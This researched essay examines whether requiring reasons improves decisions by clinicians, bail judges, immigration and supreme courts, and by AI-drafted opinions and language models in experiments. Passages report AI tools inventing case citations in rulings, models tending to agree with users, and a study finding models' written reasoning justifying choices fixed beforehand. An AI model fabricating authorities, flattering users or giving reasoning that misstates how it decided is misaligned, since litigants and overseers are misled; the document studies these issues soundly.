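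It is also unclear how much of the seven-point fall came from having to write a reason, because the alert reminded clinicians of the guideline and interrupted their work. The list of alternatives interrupted them too, and the fall in prescribing with it was only two points smaller, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial is strong evidence that the intervention as a whole changed decisions, but weaker evidence that the written reason did.

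A clinician could also have avoided the alert by recording a different diagnosis, such as a sinus infection, for which antibiotics are sometimes appropriate. But in the pilot, prescribing for all respiratory infections combined fell from 38.7 to 24.2 percent, which clinicians could not have achieved just by changing diagnoses.

Linder and colleagues (2017) followed the clinicians for a year after the interventions ended. Adjusted prescribing rates rose from 6.1 to 10.2 percent among clinicians who no longer had to give a reason, and fell from 14.2 to 11.8 percent in the comparison group, according to CIDRAP's news report *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. The gap shrank from about eight points to less than two and was no longer statistically significant. Only the clinicians who had received the peer comparison emails still prescribed significantly less.

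Eighteen months of justifying prescriptions had apparently not changed what most of these clinicians wanted to do. The alert had made prescribing more troublesome, and much of the old habit returned when it stopped. Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians quickly noticed the alerts had stopped, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves.

### A few words on the telephone

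Kentucky introduced a comparable duty for judges in June 2011. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to await trial or must first post money, known as bail. A court officer telephoned the judge within a day and described the case, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The officer also scored the defendant as low, moderate or high risk, using twelve questions about matters such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. Under the new law, the state recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

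The legislature wanted a large change. About 90 percent of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only about a third without money bail. Albright compared these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom there was no recommendation, and found that releases without money bail rose by about 50 percent. Part of the increase may have come from another change in the law, which required judges to consider the risk level in every case. Albright estimates that judges had already considered it in about 80 percent of cases, and that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff.

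Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the change eroded as judges returned to their old habits. In a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac report that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got out of jail before trial rose from 63 to 67 percent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37 percent of these defendants, overriding the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

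The rise in actual releases was small partly because many defendants could already afford bail. For those who can't, the decision matters a great deal. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes Keith White, who was arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. He couldn't afford the $7,500 bail the judge set, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

McKay also explains why a judge might be reluctant to release anyone. Everyone can see the mistake if a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody finds out if a jailed defendant would have caused no trouble. Saying "flight risk" takes a second, so having to say it does little to offset that worry. A duty to justify is not necessarily weak just because the reasons are spoken instead of written. English judges have long given their reasons largely aloud, but they argue from the facts to the result in front of the losing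 party, while the Kentucky judge only had to give a label to a court officer.

Albright's other explanation for the initial change is that judges who followed the recommendation could blame the legislature if a release went wrong. If so, the duty to give a reason may have contributed little. Albright's strongest evidence comes from people charged with minor offenses who had no risk factors. The risk level gave judges no new information about these defendants, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points. This fits Albright's explanation, but it also fits the duty to give a reason, because "flight risk" would be hardest to defend for these defendants. The recommendation and the duty to justify departures were introduced together, so the Kentucky data can't separate their effects.

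Albright found that judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. Judges also heard about the alleged offense, so defendants with the same risk might have differed in other ways. Stevenson found no effect on the racial gap in pretrial detention after accounting for different trends across the state's regions. Still, having to give a reason as vague as "flight risk" would not have stopped a biased judge, since it sounds equally acceptable for a Black or a white defendant.

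Stevenson found that missed court dates and crimes before trial increased along with releases, so whether the law improved decisions depends on how one weighs these against time in jail. Mistaken recommendations can also influence judges. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who found cases where officials had miscalculated the sentence recommended by the guidelines. When the recommendation was too high or too low, the judge's sentence tended to shift in the same direction.

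### Appeals rejected without an opinion

Officials added a demand for reasons in both the clinics and the bail courts, but the Justice Department loosened that demand for its Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews the rulings of immigration judges, including deportation orders. The department's 1999 rule, *Executive Office for Immigration Review; Board of Immigration Appeals*, first allowed a single member to affirm a ruling without an opinion if the result was correct. The department proposed a wider use of single-member decisions in 2002 and announced the final rule that August.

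According to the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA), affirmances without opinion rose from 10 percent of decisions to more than half, starting immediately after the proposal. The share of appeals that immigrants won fell from one in four to one in ten. The Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed* reported that the board rejected 86 percent of appeals in October 2002, up from 59 percent a year earlier. Between March 1 and September 24, its members issued 16,275 decisions without explanation, more than a hundred every working day.

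The theory of rationalization offers a simple explanation. A board member could reject an appeal without writing anything, but had to write an opinion to rule for the immigrant. AILA argued that this gave members a reason, perhaps an unconscious one, to uphold the immigration judge's decision. A member who leaned slightly toward the immigrant might decide that writing an opinion was not worth the work.

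But the department changed much else at the same time. It cut the board from 19 members to 11 and told members to accept an immigration judge's findings of fact unless they were clearly wrong. Previously, members could decide the facts afresh. That deference would make reversals rarer even if members wrote a long opinion in every case. Members also had to work fast to clear a large backlog. According to a lawsuit against the rule, published by AILA, they had to decide an appeal every 15 minutes on average. The plaintiffs also objected that the Attorney General would choose which members kept their jobs, which might have discouraged members from ruling against the government.

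The timing rules out some of these explanations for the early part of the rise. The Los Angeles Times found that rejections rose along with unexplained rulings, which made up more than half of all decisions by August. The new standard for reviewing facts was part of the final rule, which also set a six-month transition before the board would shrink. However, members already knew about the planned cuts and the pressure to hurry. They may also have begun with the weakest appeals, which would have raised the rejection rate without changing the result of any case. The loss of reasons probably contributed to the fall in immigrants' success, but the published figures can't show how much.

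The government said that members still considered every appeal carefully. In a later defense of the rule, the Department of Justice reported that the board had cut its pending cases from 56,000 in August 2002 to about 28,000 by January 2006, and that the rate at which federal courts reversed its decisions had not changed significantly. Many more mistakes would probably have led to more reversals, so the steady rate is some evidence against a collapse in quality. But the courts saw only the cases that immigrants took further, and they also deferred to the original findings of fact, so the rate doesn't show that the additional rejections were right.

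### Courts choose which rulings to explain

Comparing a court's rulings that have opinions with its rulings that have none is misleading, because judges decide which rulings to explain. Oldfather found that American courts mostly follow loose guidelines, which let judges omit an opinion when they think the case doesn't need one. Judges also have less time to write. The federal appeal courts received more than fifteen times as many cases in 2003 as in 1960.

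Suppose a court hears a hundred appeals. Eighty are hopeless, and the judges reject each in a single sentence. The other twenty are difficult, so the judges write opinions, and ten succeed. Appellants win half the cases with opinions and none of the others, but the opinions may not have changed any result, because the judges write them only for appeals that are already difficult.

At the immigration board, the procedure itself created the bias. Members could use the unexplained order only to affirm, so immigrants lost every case decided that way. AILA avoided this problem by comparing immigrants' overall success rate at the board before and after the change, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the change from the effects of the other reforms.

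Published opinions can also look better reasoned than a court's work as a whole, because judges can issue a one-line order when an affirmance "won't write". The antibiotic records have a similar gap, because clinicians who changed their minds about a prescription canceled it and wrote nothing. The typed justifications therefore cover only the prescriptions that the requirement did not prevent.

The antibiotic trial largely avoided the problem because it randomly assigned who had to give reasons. Kentucky's law provides the next best evidence because the risk score, rather than the judge, determined which departures needed a reason.

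### The Supreme Court's emergency orders

The United States Supreme Court decides about fifty to eighty cases a year after full briefing and argument, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The “Interim Docket” or “Shadow Docket”* (2026). It also issues thousands of shorter orders. Some of these answer emergency requests, for example to let a government policy take effect while lower courts consider whether it is legal. The justices have to decide these requests quickly and rarely hear oral argument. By the summer of 2025, the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy institute, had counted seven cases in which the Court sided with the Trump administration without giving any analysis. In one, it let the administration end the temporary legal status of hundreds of thousands of immigrants.

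Justice Elena Kagan told a judicial conference in July 2025 that the growing number of such orders gave the Court a responsibility to explain them better. Days later, The Washington Times (2025) reported, Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned of a "lock-in effect", in which the Court might put a snap judgment in a written opinion that turned out not to reflect its final view. CNN's Fritze reported that Kavanaugh also said the Court now wrote much more on these orders than it used to.

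In a September dissent, Kagan wrote that the Court never grants emergency relief with its "normal hallmarks of deliberation" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Kagan Steps Up Criticism of Emergency Rulings in Trump Cases*, 2025). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson called the orders "scratch-paper" work and said the Court had ignored the harm they could do (Berg, *Justice Jackson Slams Court's 'Oblivious' Emergency Orders*, 2026).

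Kavanaugh's worry has some experimental support, since Liu's judges became more confident when they defended a decision they had already made. Justice Kennedy did change sides in *Lee v. Weisman* after months of work on a draft, but that draft was unpublished, and Kavanaugh was talking about published opinions. The justices could perhaps get some of the discipline of writing without the public commitment by circulating written reasons among themselves. That would not help the lower courts, which are Kagan's other concern.

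Lower-court judges have to work out what an unexplained order means for the next case. In PBS's *Kagan criticizes fellow justices over lack of explanation*, the journalist Amy Howe described a case in which the administration gave three reasons for its request and the Supreme Court granted it without indicating which reason it accepted. Two of the three might be irrelevant to a similar dispute a month later, and the judge in that dispute can only guess which. According to the television station KEYT, lower courts have struggled for months to decide whether emergency orders count as precedent.

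In *The (Not-So-)Interim Docket*, law professor Stephen Vladeck points out that two justices, one of them Kavanaugh, had recently scolded lower-court judges for failing to follow such orders. This weakens the case for leaving the orders unexplained, because if they are too provisional to explain, it seems unfair to expect other judges to apply them in new cases. Without stated reasons, the justices can also treat the next case differently, while lower-court judges can't. Vladeck adds that many effects of the orders aren't provisional. People deported to a distant country or dismissed from a federal job may never get back what they lost.

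None of this shows that having to write explanations would have changed the results. The justices chose which orders to explain, and they may have had good reasons for the seven they left unexplained. But a majority that doesn't have to explain an order can act at once, without first agreeing on a reason, something the justices failed to do in the snail darter case.

### Why some duties wore off

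In practice, a duty to justify often applies to only one of the possible outcomes. Clinicians had to explain prescribing an antibiotic but not withholding one, and Kentucky judges had to explain money bail but not release. In each case, officials had in effect chosen a default and made departures from it more work. At the immigration board, the default was to reject the appeal. Such a duty therefore pushes decisions toward the default, and whether it improves them depends heavily on whether the default is good. Solid medical evidence supported the antibiotic guideline, while the immigration default rested only on the assumption that the first judge was usually right.

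Both the clinics and the bail courts had a default, so the default alone can't explain why the duty worked better in the clinics. Giving a reason took more effort there. A clinician had to stop and write a sentence about a particular patient, while a judge already on the telephone had to add only a word or two. The clinician also had more to lose by giving a poor reason, because colleagues would open the same record at the patient's next visit. In Kentucky, the judge gave the reason to a court officer who had no power to overrule the judge.

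Having an audience can change decisions without improving them. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examined bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before an election, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and they went back to normal shortly afterward. Crimes and missed court dates before trial hardly changed, so the voters' attention did not make the decisions noticeably more accurate.

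Boilerplate, or stock wording that fits almost any case, removes both the effort and the risk of justifying a decision. Kentucky judges used "flight risk" this way, and online platforms do the same with the standard reasons they attach to automated decisions to remove posts. The antibiotic alert made boilerplate harder to use by leaving the box blank, though clinicians could still type "patient insisted" every time.

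The judges may also have had more to lose. A clinician who refuses to prescribe an antibiotic risks annoying a patient, whereas a judge who releases the wrong person risks a public scandal and perhaps losing an election. An alert like the one in the clinics might have done little to overcome a fear that strong.

The antibiotic trial may also have been too short to reveal the same erosion. Clinicians had to justify their prescriptions for only eighteen months, and in Albright's data the change in bail decisions still looked large over about the first two years after Kentucky's law took effect. With a few more years of practice, the clinicians might also have settled on a stock justification like "flight risk".

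## When clerks or AI systems write the judge's reasons

A judge who has no stock phrase to use can still have someone else write the reasons. In the American federal courts, law clerks, usually recent law graduates, draft most opinions, and the judge edits them. Richard Posner, whom Oldfather quotes, wrote that many appellate judges have never actually written an opinion. If judges discover that a ruling "won't write" by trying to write it, a judge who only decides and edits may never find out.

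### The dispute over law clerks

Posner believed that writing links the unconscious mind to the pen, and that a judge who does not write loses this link. He also called delegation a traditional way to avoid confronting the consequences of one's decisions. McGowan, whom Oldfather also cites, argued that an editor does not have to choose words as systematically as a writer, and is further removed from the parties and their dispute.

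Judge Alex Kozinski admitted that few judges draft their opinions from scratch. According to *The Brains Behind Blackmun* (Garrow, 2005), he acknowledged "the pressure to give away essential pieces of your job" and thought that only a judge's own sense of responsibility guarantees that the judge is not rubber-stamping a clerk's work. On this view, editing can be a real check on a clerk's draft, but nobody outside the judge's chambers can tell whether it was in a given case.

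Oldfather thinks the harm from delegating an opinion depends on the case. If the result is obvious and the opinion only records it, the judge loses nothing by delegating. If writing would improve the analysis, it improves the clerk's analysis instead of the judge's. He suspects that editing disciplines thought less than writing does, but considers the question open. His worry about verbal overshadowing, in which putting reasons into words makes a judgment worse, suggests an exception. In those cases, a judge might do better to decide first and then have a clerk write the reasons.

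The check could also still work if the clerk tests whether the ruling can be supported. A clerk who finds no support can say so, as one of Marshall's clerks did after noticing that the legislative history in *Fri* favored the other side. The clerk may even test the ruling better than the judge would, having no earlier decision to defend. But a clerk also has good reason to please the judge, and may keep looking for a passable argument after the judge would have given up. Some drafters, such as a party to the case, would never report that they had found no support. In 2004 the Third Circuit sharply criticized a trial judge for adopting an opinion that one of the parties had written.

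Justice Blackmun's papers show that his clerks tested the reasoning in draft opinions. In the summer of 1972, George Frampton was revising the opinions in *Roe v. Wade* and its companion case, which established a constitutional right to abortion. He warned Blackmun that the earlier draft had given the right to privacy little more than a sentence and a string of citations, and that a new use of the right needed considerable explanation. He regretted that he had run out of time to do more. The next clerk, Randall Bezanson, questioned Frampton's proposal that states could restrict abortion only once the fetus was viable, arguing that a state's interest in safe medical procedures begins earlier. Blackmun adopted all of Bezanson's recommendations, which changed the rule but not who won.

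It is less clear how much of this testing affected Blackmun's own thinking. In 1986 the clerk Pamela Karlan took the lead in writing his dissent in *Bowers v. Hardwick*, which defended a right to sexual privacy and relied explicitly on *Roe*. When an interviewer asked nine years later whether *Roe* had led him to that dissent, Blackmun answered, "Never thought about that one, but maybe they go together." He later named it his best opinion. He may have forgotten, though Garrow saw no sign of failing memory in the interviews. A judge who barely knows the reasons published under his name will hardly feel bound by them, even if lawyers can quote them to him.

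Blackmun is an extreme example. Garrow found that he gave his clerks more control than any of the other fifteen justices of the past half-century whose papers were public.

### Experiments on delegated reasons

In the third experiment of the 2018 article, Liu tested the effect of delegating the writing on Chinese judges. The arrangement resembled a judge handing an opinion to a law clerk, and Liu found that it reinforced the judges' biases. If this is right, delegation does harm beyond losing the benefit of writing. A judge who has already decided receives a competent defense of the decision, and reading it may remove any remaining doubts. But the article seems to have overstated the benefit of writing, so its finding on delegation needs confirmation.

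In *How do judges use large language models*, Liu and Li (2025) studied a court in Shenzhen, China, that systematically uses a language model to generate opinions. The judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasoning for it, and the judge revises the reasoning and issues the judgment. Liu and Li expect this order to last however good the models become, because the judge remains accountable for the ruling. They predicted that this process would amplify errors by reinforcing what judges already believed, but their experiment with real judges gave mixed results.

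Using a model instead of a clerk could also make matters worse. Liu said in the HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025) that it is "pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want", and that this might reduce self-reflection. A clerk who spends three days failing to justify a ruling will probably tell the judge, whereas a model may produce a fluent draft in a minute, and the judge can learn little from its fluency about how strained the argument is.

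Workload may matter as well. According to the court's own figures, reported in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026), each judge in the city handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before. That is about three every working day. Many of them may be simple, but the pace leaves judges little time to rewrite the model's reasons, let alone abandon the result.

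### From a useful paragraph to invented cases

In September 2023 Lord Justice Colin Birss, of the Court of Appeal in London, said he had asked ChatGPT to summarize an area of law and had put the resulting paragraph in a judgment. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, quotes his explanation that he already knew the answer, because he "was about to write a paragraph that said that". Birss could therefore check every line, and the paragraph described the law without arguing for a result. Judges probably lose very little by delegating this kind of writing.

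ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out made-up quotations, misstated case outcomes and allegations that nobody had made. A Georgia appeal court overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge's order relied on fake cases. In the New Jersey case, neither the judge, Julien Neals, nor his intern caught the errors. Neals blamed the intern's use of AI and banned the technology in his chambers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

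These rulings are direct evidence that editing can fail as a check. They don't show that the results were wrong, since real authorities might have supported them. But a judge who needs a case on some point and can't find one has a reason to think that, in the judges' phrase, the opinion "won't write". If a model produces a fake one, the draft looks acceptable and the judge gets no such warning.

Higher courts have started to object. Legaltech Monitor's *In Opinion Footnote, 5th Circuit Calls Out Trial Judge's AI Use* (2026) reports that Judge Edith Jones, writing for the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit early in 2026, used Senator Chuck Grassley's words to say that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

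Guidance to judges varies. Judges in England and Wales have had cautious official approval to use AI in writing opinions since around the start of 2024. Pakistan's Supreme Court has told judges to verify any AI-generated references and preserve human oversight. In the United States, individual judges often set the rules for their own staff. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) found that few use it daily. One judge allows AI only within established legal research tools and for summarizing long materials, while another allows it for writing a birthday poem but not for work on cases.

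Checking citations protects litigants from fake cases, but it does not discipline a judge's thinking the way drafting the reasons does. A judge could verify every citation in a polished defense of a ruling reached out of prejudice.

### A trial with 1,559 judges

The largest body of evidence on judges who use these tools comes from Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built an assistant called JudgeGPT for the country's trial courts and randomly divided 1,559 judges into three groups. One group of 1,197 received the assistant and training in how to use it. Another 180 received the assistant and a general course on law and technology instead of the training, and 182 took only the general course.

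| Measure | Result for the assistant with training |
|---|---|
| Cases resolved | 6.3% more per year in a district with a typical share of these judges |
| Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases | Less than 1% lower |
| Quality, comparing each judge's opinions before and after | A language model preferred the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons, against 42% for judges without the assistant |
| Length, readability and number of legal arguments | No clear change |
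| Biased language about women or religion | No clear change |

Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model about as often as they agreed with each other, which makes the quality scores more credible. But the judges supplied the opinions as part of the course and may have chosen ones they were proud of.

The trial did not test whether judges with the assistant ruled for a different party in similar cases. The number of appeals is an ambiguous substitute, because a losing party might decide not to appeal either because the ruling was right or because a fluent opinion hid what was wrong with it. Reversals would be more informative, but Mehmood and colleagues expect to wait several years for them. No one has yet measured whether drafting with AI changes who wins in real courts.

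The judges' requests to JudgeGPT suggest how much of the reasoning they did themselves. Nearly 60 percent asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already reached a conclusion and wanted the model to write or polish the text. In another fifth, the judge asked for something more substantial, such as an assessment of the right decision or an order written with little guidance.

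Training seems to have encouraged judges to decide for themselves and then have the model carry out the decision. Mehmood and colleagues welcome this because they reasonably want the judge to stay in charge. But Liu and Li found the same order in Shenzhen, where the reasons come too late to inform the first decision. A judge who asks the model an open question before deciding gives up some control but may learn something that changes the ruling.

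### Will every result now write?

If a model can quickly write a respectable opinion for any result, having to give reasons would seem to constrain nobody. This argument is strong as far as the effort of drafting is concerned, as the damages example showed.

Some rulings could still be hard to draft if the model is allowed to cite only real authorities. JudgeGPT searches 129,235 Pakistani court opinions and statutes, and it is instructed to cite only cases from that collection. Its footnotes link to the source text, so a judge who checks them should notice when nothing supports the ruling. But it bases its search terms on the judge's request, so a judge who asks for reasons to convict will probably get passages that favor conviction.

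The constraint that an opinion places on later decisions is harder to automate away, because lawyers can quote its reasons in the next case whoever wrote them. But a model can also write the argument for distinguishing the old case. The judge is then held back mainly by the risk of losing credibility, which depends on readers noticing the inconsistency.

Commitment restrains trial judges less. Oldfather notes that trial rulings do not strictly bind later courts, so a careless reason in one is less likely to cause trouble in another case. That risk is presumably even lower in China, where courts may not cite most earlier decisions. Commitment therefore probably restrains the judges in Shenzhen and in the Pakistani trial only a little, and easier drafting could do more to weaken the duty to justify in their courts than in a supreme court.

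Judges who no longer draft also lose the time they would have spent thinking. A forced wait of one minute seemed to help judges in Liu's study about as much as writing did. A court could therefore keep its drafting tools and restore some of that time by using a program that makes the judge pause, or enter reasons for both outcomes, before it produces a draft.

### The model as critic

A judge can also use a model to test a draft. In Judicature's *Judging AI*, an American judge describes trying generative AI for summarizing evidence, drafting factual findings and reviewing the chambers' own work. A judge could ask a model for the best opinion in favor of the losing side and compare it with the draft. If the model's opinion is better, the judge learns roughly what a failed attempt to justify the decision would have revealed, without weeks of work.

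A model has no career to protect, so it might criticize more freely than a clerk, although language models also tend to agree with their users. The harder problem is that a model can produce objections to a sound opinion as well as a bad one, so the judge still has to decide which objections are good. That takes some of the effort the model was supposed to save.

Losing parties can use the same tools, and they have more reason to look for faults. Litigants found the errors in Mississippi and New Jersey. If these tools also make opinions easier to check, weak reasons could become easier to write but riskier to publish. Easier checking would help most where the losing party can afford an appeal.

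The Pakistani judges rarely asked JudgeGPT to criticize their reasoning. Nobody seems to have tested whether such criticism would lead judges to abandon rulings they could not defend. A court could test this by having judges reach a tentative decision, then giving half of them a draft that supports it and the other half drafts for both sides, and counting how many in each group change their minds.

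## Experiments that required AI models to give reasons

An experimenter can put the same case to a language model hundreds of times, with and without requiring it to give reasons. Experiments on models can therefore avoid the small groups that weakened the studies of judges.

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, given the user's question and everything it has written so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. Reasons the model writes before its verdict, such as "the tenant gave notice two days late", therefore help to determine the verdict, while reasons it writes afterwards come too late to change it.

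Asking a model for reasons can affect its answer even when the answer comes first, because the model processes the whole instruction before it starts to write. "Decide and explain" may produce a different answer from "reply A or B only". This is similar to a judge deciding a case knowing that they must then write an opinion.

Diffusion language models fill in a whole stretch of text over several passes instead of writing it in order. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) shows that such a model can finalize its answer while the reasoning printed above it is still unsettled, although a reader would assume that the reasoning came first. In one setup with a separate slot for the answer, filling that slot later improved accuracy in all three models tested.

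### Reasoning before the visible answer

Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before their answer, and companies often hide this passage or show only a summary. A model that prints a verdict and then its reasons may already have written several pages about the case. The order of the visible text is therefore weak evidence of whether the model reasoned before it decided.

Hidden reasoning also makes it harder to find a control group. A model told to reply with a single letter may still reason at length before answering. The experiment would then compare a model that has reasoned with one that has reasoned and also explained itself.

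An AI model that writes its reasons first may still have made its decision before writing them. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models that had to choose whether to call a tool, meaning an outside program. Using a simple statistical test of a model's internal activity, they could predict its choice with very high confidence, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity to push the model toward the opposite choice, its behavior changed in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and the task, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice.

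*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) describes a more gradual process in three open models working on problems with several correct solutions. The models' typical commitment to their final answer reached 90 percent only 40 to 80 percent of the way through the reasoning. It also rose sharply when they first tried out a possible solution. Perhaps a model can settle a simple choice about a tool at once but has to search for the solution to a puzzle. If so, reasons written before a decision are more likely to affect the harder decisions.

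### About 50,000 legal decisions

The most direct test of how a duty to justify affects AI models' decisions is a 2026 study by Katz and Zamir. They gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash short legal cases in which a formal rule could conflict with what seemed just, and compared the answers with those of laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The six experiments produced about 50,000 decisions.

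The human participants balanced justice with the legal rules. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, both in their decisions and in their reasons, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. Requiring reasons changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models'.

One possible explanation is that the models already enforced the rule in almost every case. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model told to follow the law enforces the rule in 97 of 100 hard cases, while people enforce it in 60. If having to give reasons makes decision-makers stricter, it could add up to 40 cases for people but only 3 for the model. A tiny effect on the model would then be weak evidence of whether having to give reasons can make it follow a rule.

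But this limit applies only to how much stricter the models could become. If the demand for reasons had led them to look for grounds for an exception, they could have moved a long way from the rule, and apparently they did not. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that asking these models for reasons does not make them more flexible, but weak evidence that it could not make a less rigid model stricter. A model told to decide by justice would be a better test of whether giving reasons can make a model stricter, because it starts far from the rule.

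The models became somewhat less rigid when Katz and Zamir gave them other instructions, either to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would decide. Both instructions gave the models something new to take into account, which a request for reasons alone does not. A model told to follow the law can answer such a request by citing the rule.

Hidden reasoning cannot fully explain why requiring reasons had little effect. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason before they answer, so requiring visible reasons might have added little. But GPT-4o has no hidden reasoning stage, and the requirement made little difference for it either.

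The theory that having to give reasons burdens the decision-maker suggests another explanation. A model can draft a justification for either side in seconds, and if each case comes in a new conversation, it never has to apply the reasons it gave in earlier cases. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) point out in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* that a model does not hope for promotion or have a professional reputation to maintain.

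Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied far less than people's. A model that returns nearly the same verdict every time resembles the judge in the damages example whose preference was too strong to be restrained by having to give reasons. Courts may welcome that consistency, but if the verdict is wrong, the model will repeat the mistake in every similar case.

### A formalist in the war crimes appeal

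An earlier experiment found the same adherence to legal rules. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to American federal judges. Like the law students who had decided the same case, and unlike the judges, GPT-4o was strongly influenced by the precedent but not by how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked.

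This experiment varied only the precedent and the defendant, so it did not test a duty to justify. It does suggest that GPT-4o's decisions were already unaffected by sympathy, one of the influences that written reasons might restrain. In Liu's robbery case, by contrast, the bribe had made the judges harsher, so there was a bias that writing reasons could correct.

The strong effect of precedent seems to conflict with Katz and Zamir's finding that precedents made little difference to the models. But the appeal depended on a disputed legal question, and the precedent was the main guide to answering it. When a rule already gives a clear answer, a model that follows the rule has less need for an earlier case.

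GPT-4o's judgments of fairness may already have been close to the rule in some disputes. *AI and the Law*, which summarizes this line of research, describes an experiment on contracts in which one side had fallen into genuine hardship. People sometimes gave up their rights or shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct. If a decision-maker already thinks the rule is fair, having to justify the decision under the rule creates no conflict.

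### Explanations that changed opinions on housing

Requiring reasons had a much larger effect on models in an experiment that involved no legal rule. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer a survey as American residents with a given party and type of housing. The questions were about an affordable-housing project either an eighth of a mile or two miles from the resident's home. Three models answered matched questions with a choice only, with a choice followed by a brief explanation, and with the explanation before the choice.

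The table compares each format that included explanations with the choice-only format, using 360 pairs of answers per model. The answers were on a four-point scale, and a negative shift means less support for the project.

| Model | Answers that differed, choice first | Answers that differed, explanation first | Average shift, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% | −0.16 |
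| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% | −0.01 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% | −0.36 |

These models pick words partly at random and may answer differently the second time, so the choice-first column is a useful check. Qwen and Gemma rarely changed their answers when they chose first, so writing the explanation first probably caused most of their changes in the other format. The evidence is weaker for Phi-4, which changed a fifth of its answers even when it chose first. Phi-4's changes also went in both directions about equally often, so they nearly cancel out in the average.

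The choice-first format did not completely prevent explanations from influencing choices. Each run included several questions, so when the model answered one, its input may have included its explanation of the previous answer.

Explanations mentioned distance more often when they came first, by 32 percentage points for Qwen, 34 for Phi-4 and 14 for Gemma. A model that has just written about how near the project is might give that fact more weight. But Cai and colleagues warn that counting words does not show how a model reached its answer, and they did not test whether mentioning distance caused the changes.

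In this experiment, a model could easily write a respectable sentence for or against the project, so either answer could be defended. The explanation seems to have affected the choice by adding text before it, which is closer to a judge deliberating than to a judge discovering that a ruling "won't write".

### Short and long explanations of a gamble

In some tasks, researchers have a standard for judging whether a changed answer is better. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked twenty models to choose between pairs of gambles. Their standard of rationality was a person who cares only about the average payoff. One pair offered 3,500 for certain or an 80 percent chance of 5,000. That person would take the risky option because it is worth 4,000 on average.

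The models had to reply with a letter only, a letter and one sentence of explanation, or a letter and a brief mathematical explanation. Most models came closer to the standard when they had to add one sentence, but Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from it with either kind of explanation. The models were often less rational when asked for mathematics than when asked for a sentence.

Ge and colleagues suggest that models without training in mathematical reasoning may respond to a request for mathematics by writing more without reasoning better. Explanations had less effect on models with this training. More than half of these reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, were highly stable across the three formats. They may have worked out the average payoffs before answering, even when not asked for an explanation.

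The instructions mentioned the letter before the explanation, and Ge and colleagues did not test the opposite order. If a model without hidden reasoning gave the letter first, its explanation came too late to affect its choice, so the request itself must have changed the choice. If the model did the sum before giving the letter, writing the explanation could have helped. The experiment shows that asking for an explanation affects choices, but not whether the effect comes from the request itself or from writing the explanation.

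"More rational" here also means only more likely to choose the option with the higher average payoff. Someone who needs 3,000 to pay the rent has a good reason to take the certain 3,500 even if the gamble pays more on average, so a change toward this standard is not an improvement for everybody.

### Why the results differ

The task probably explains much of the difference between these experiments' results. Katz and Zamir gave the models a rule and told them to follow the law, which together nearly settled the answer. In the housing survey, the model had to guess the opinion of an imaginary resident, and several answers were reasonable, so a few sentences about distance could be enough to change its choice. The gambles fall in between, because a model can calculate which option pays more on average but may still favor the safer one.

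The studies also used different models. The format part of the housing study used fairly small open models that do not reason at length before answering, whereas Katz and Zamir used larger commercial ones. The results for gambles suggest that this difference matters, since reasoning models were generally more stable.

The evidence is clearest for the effect of order, because Cai and colleagues changed only the format and kept the model and questions the same. In all three of their models, asking for reasons before the decision changed more answers than asking for them afterwards. A designer who wants the reasons to influence the decision should therefore put them first, at least in models without hidden reasoning, though that influence may not be desirable.

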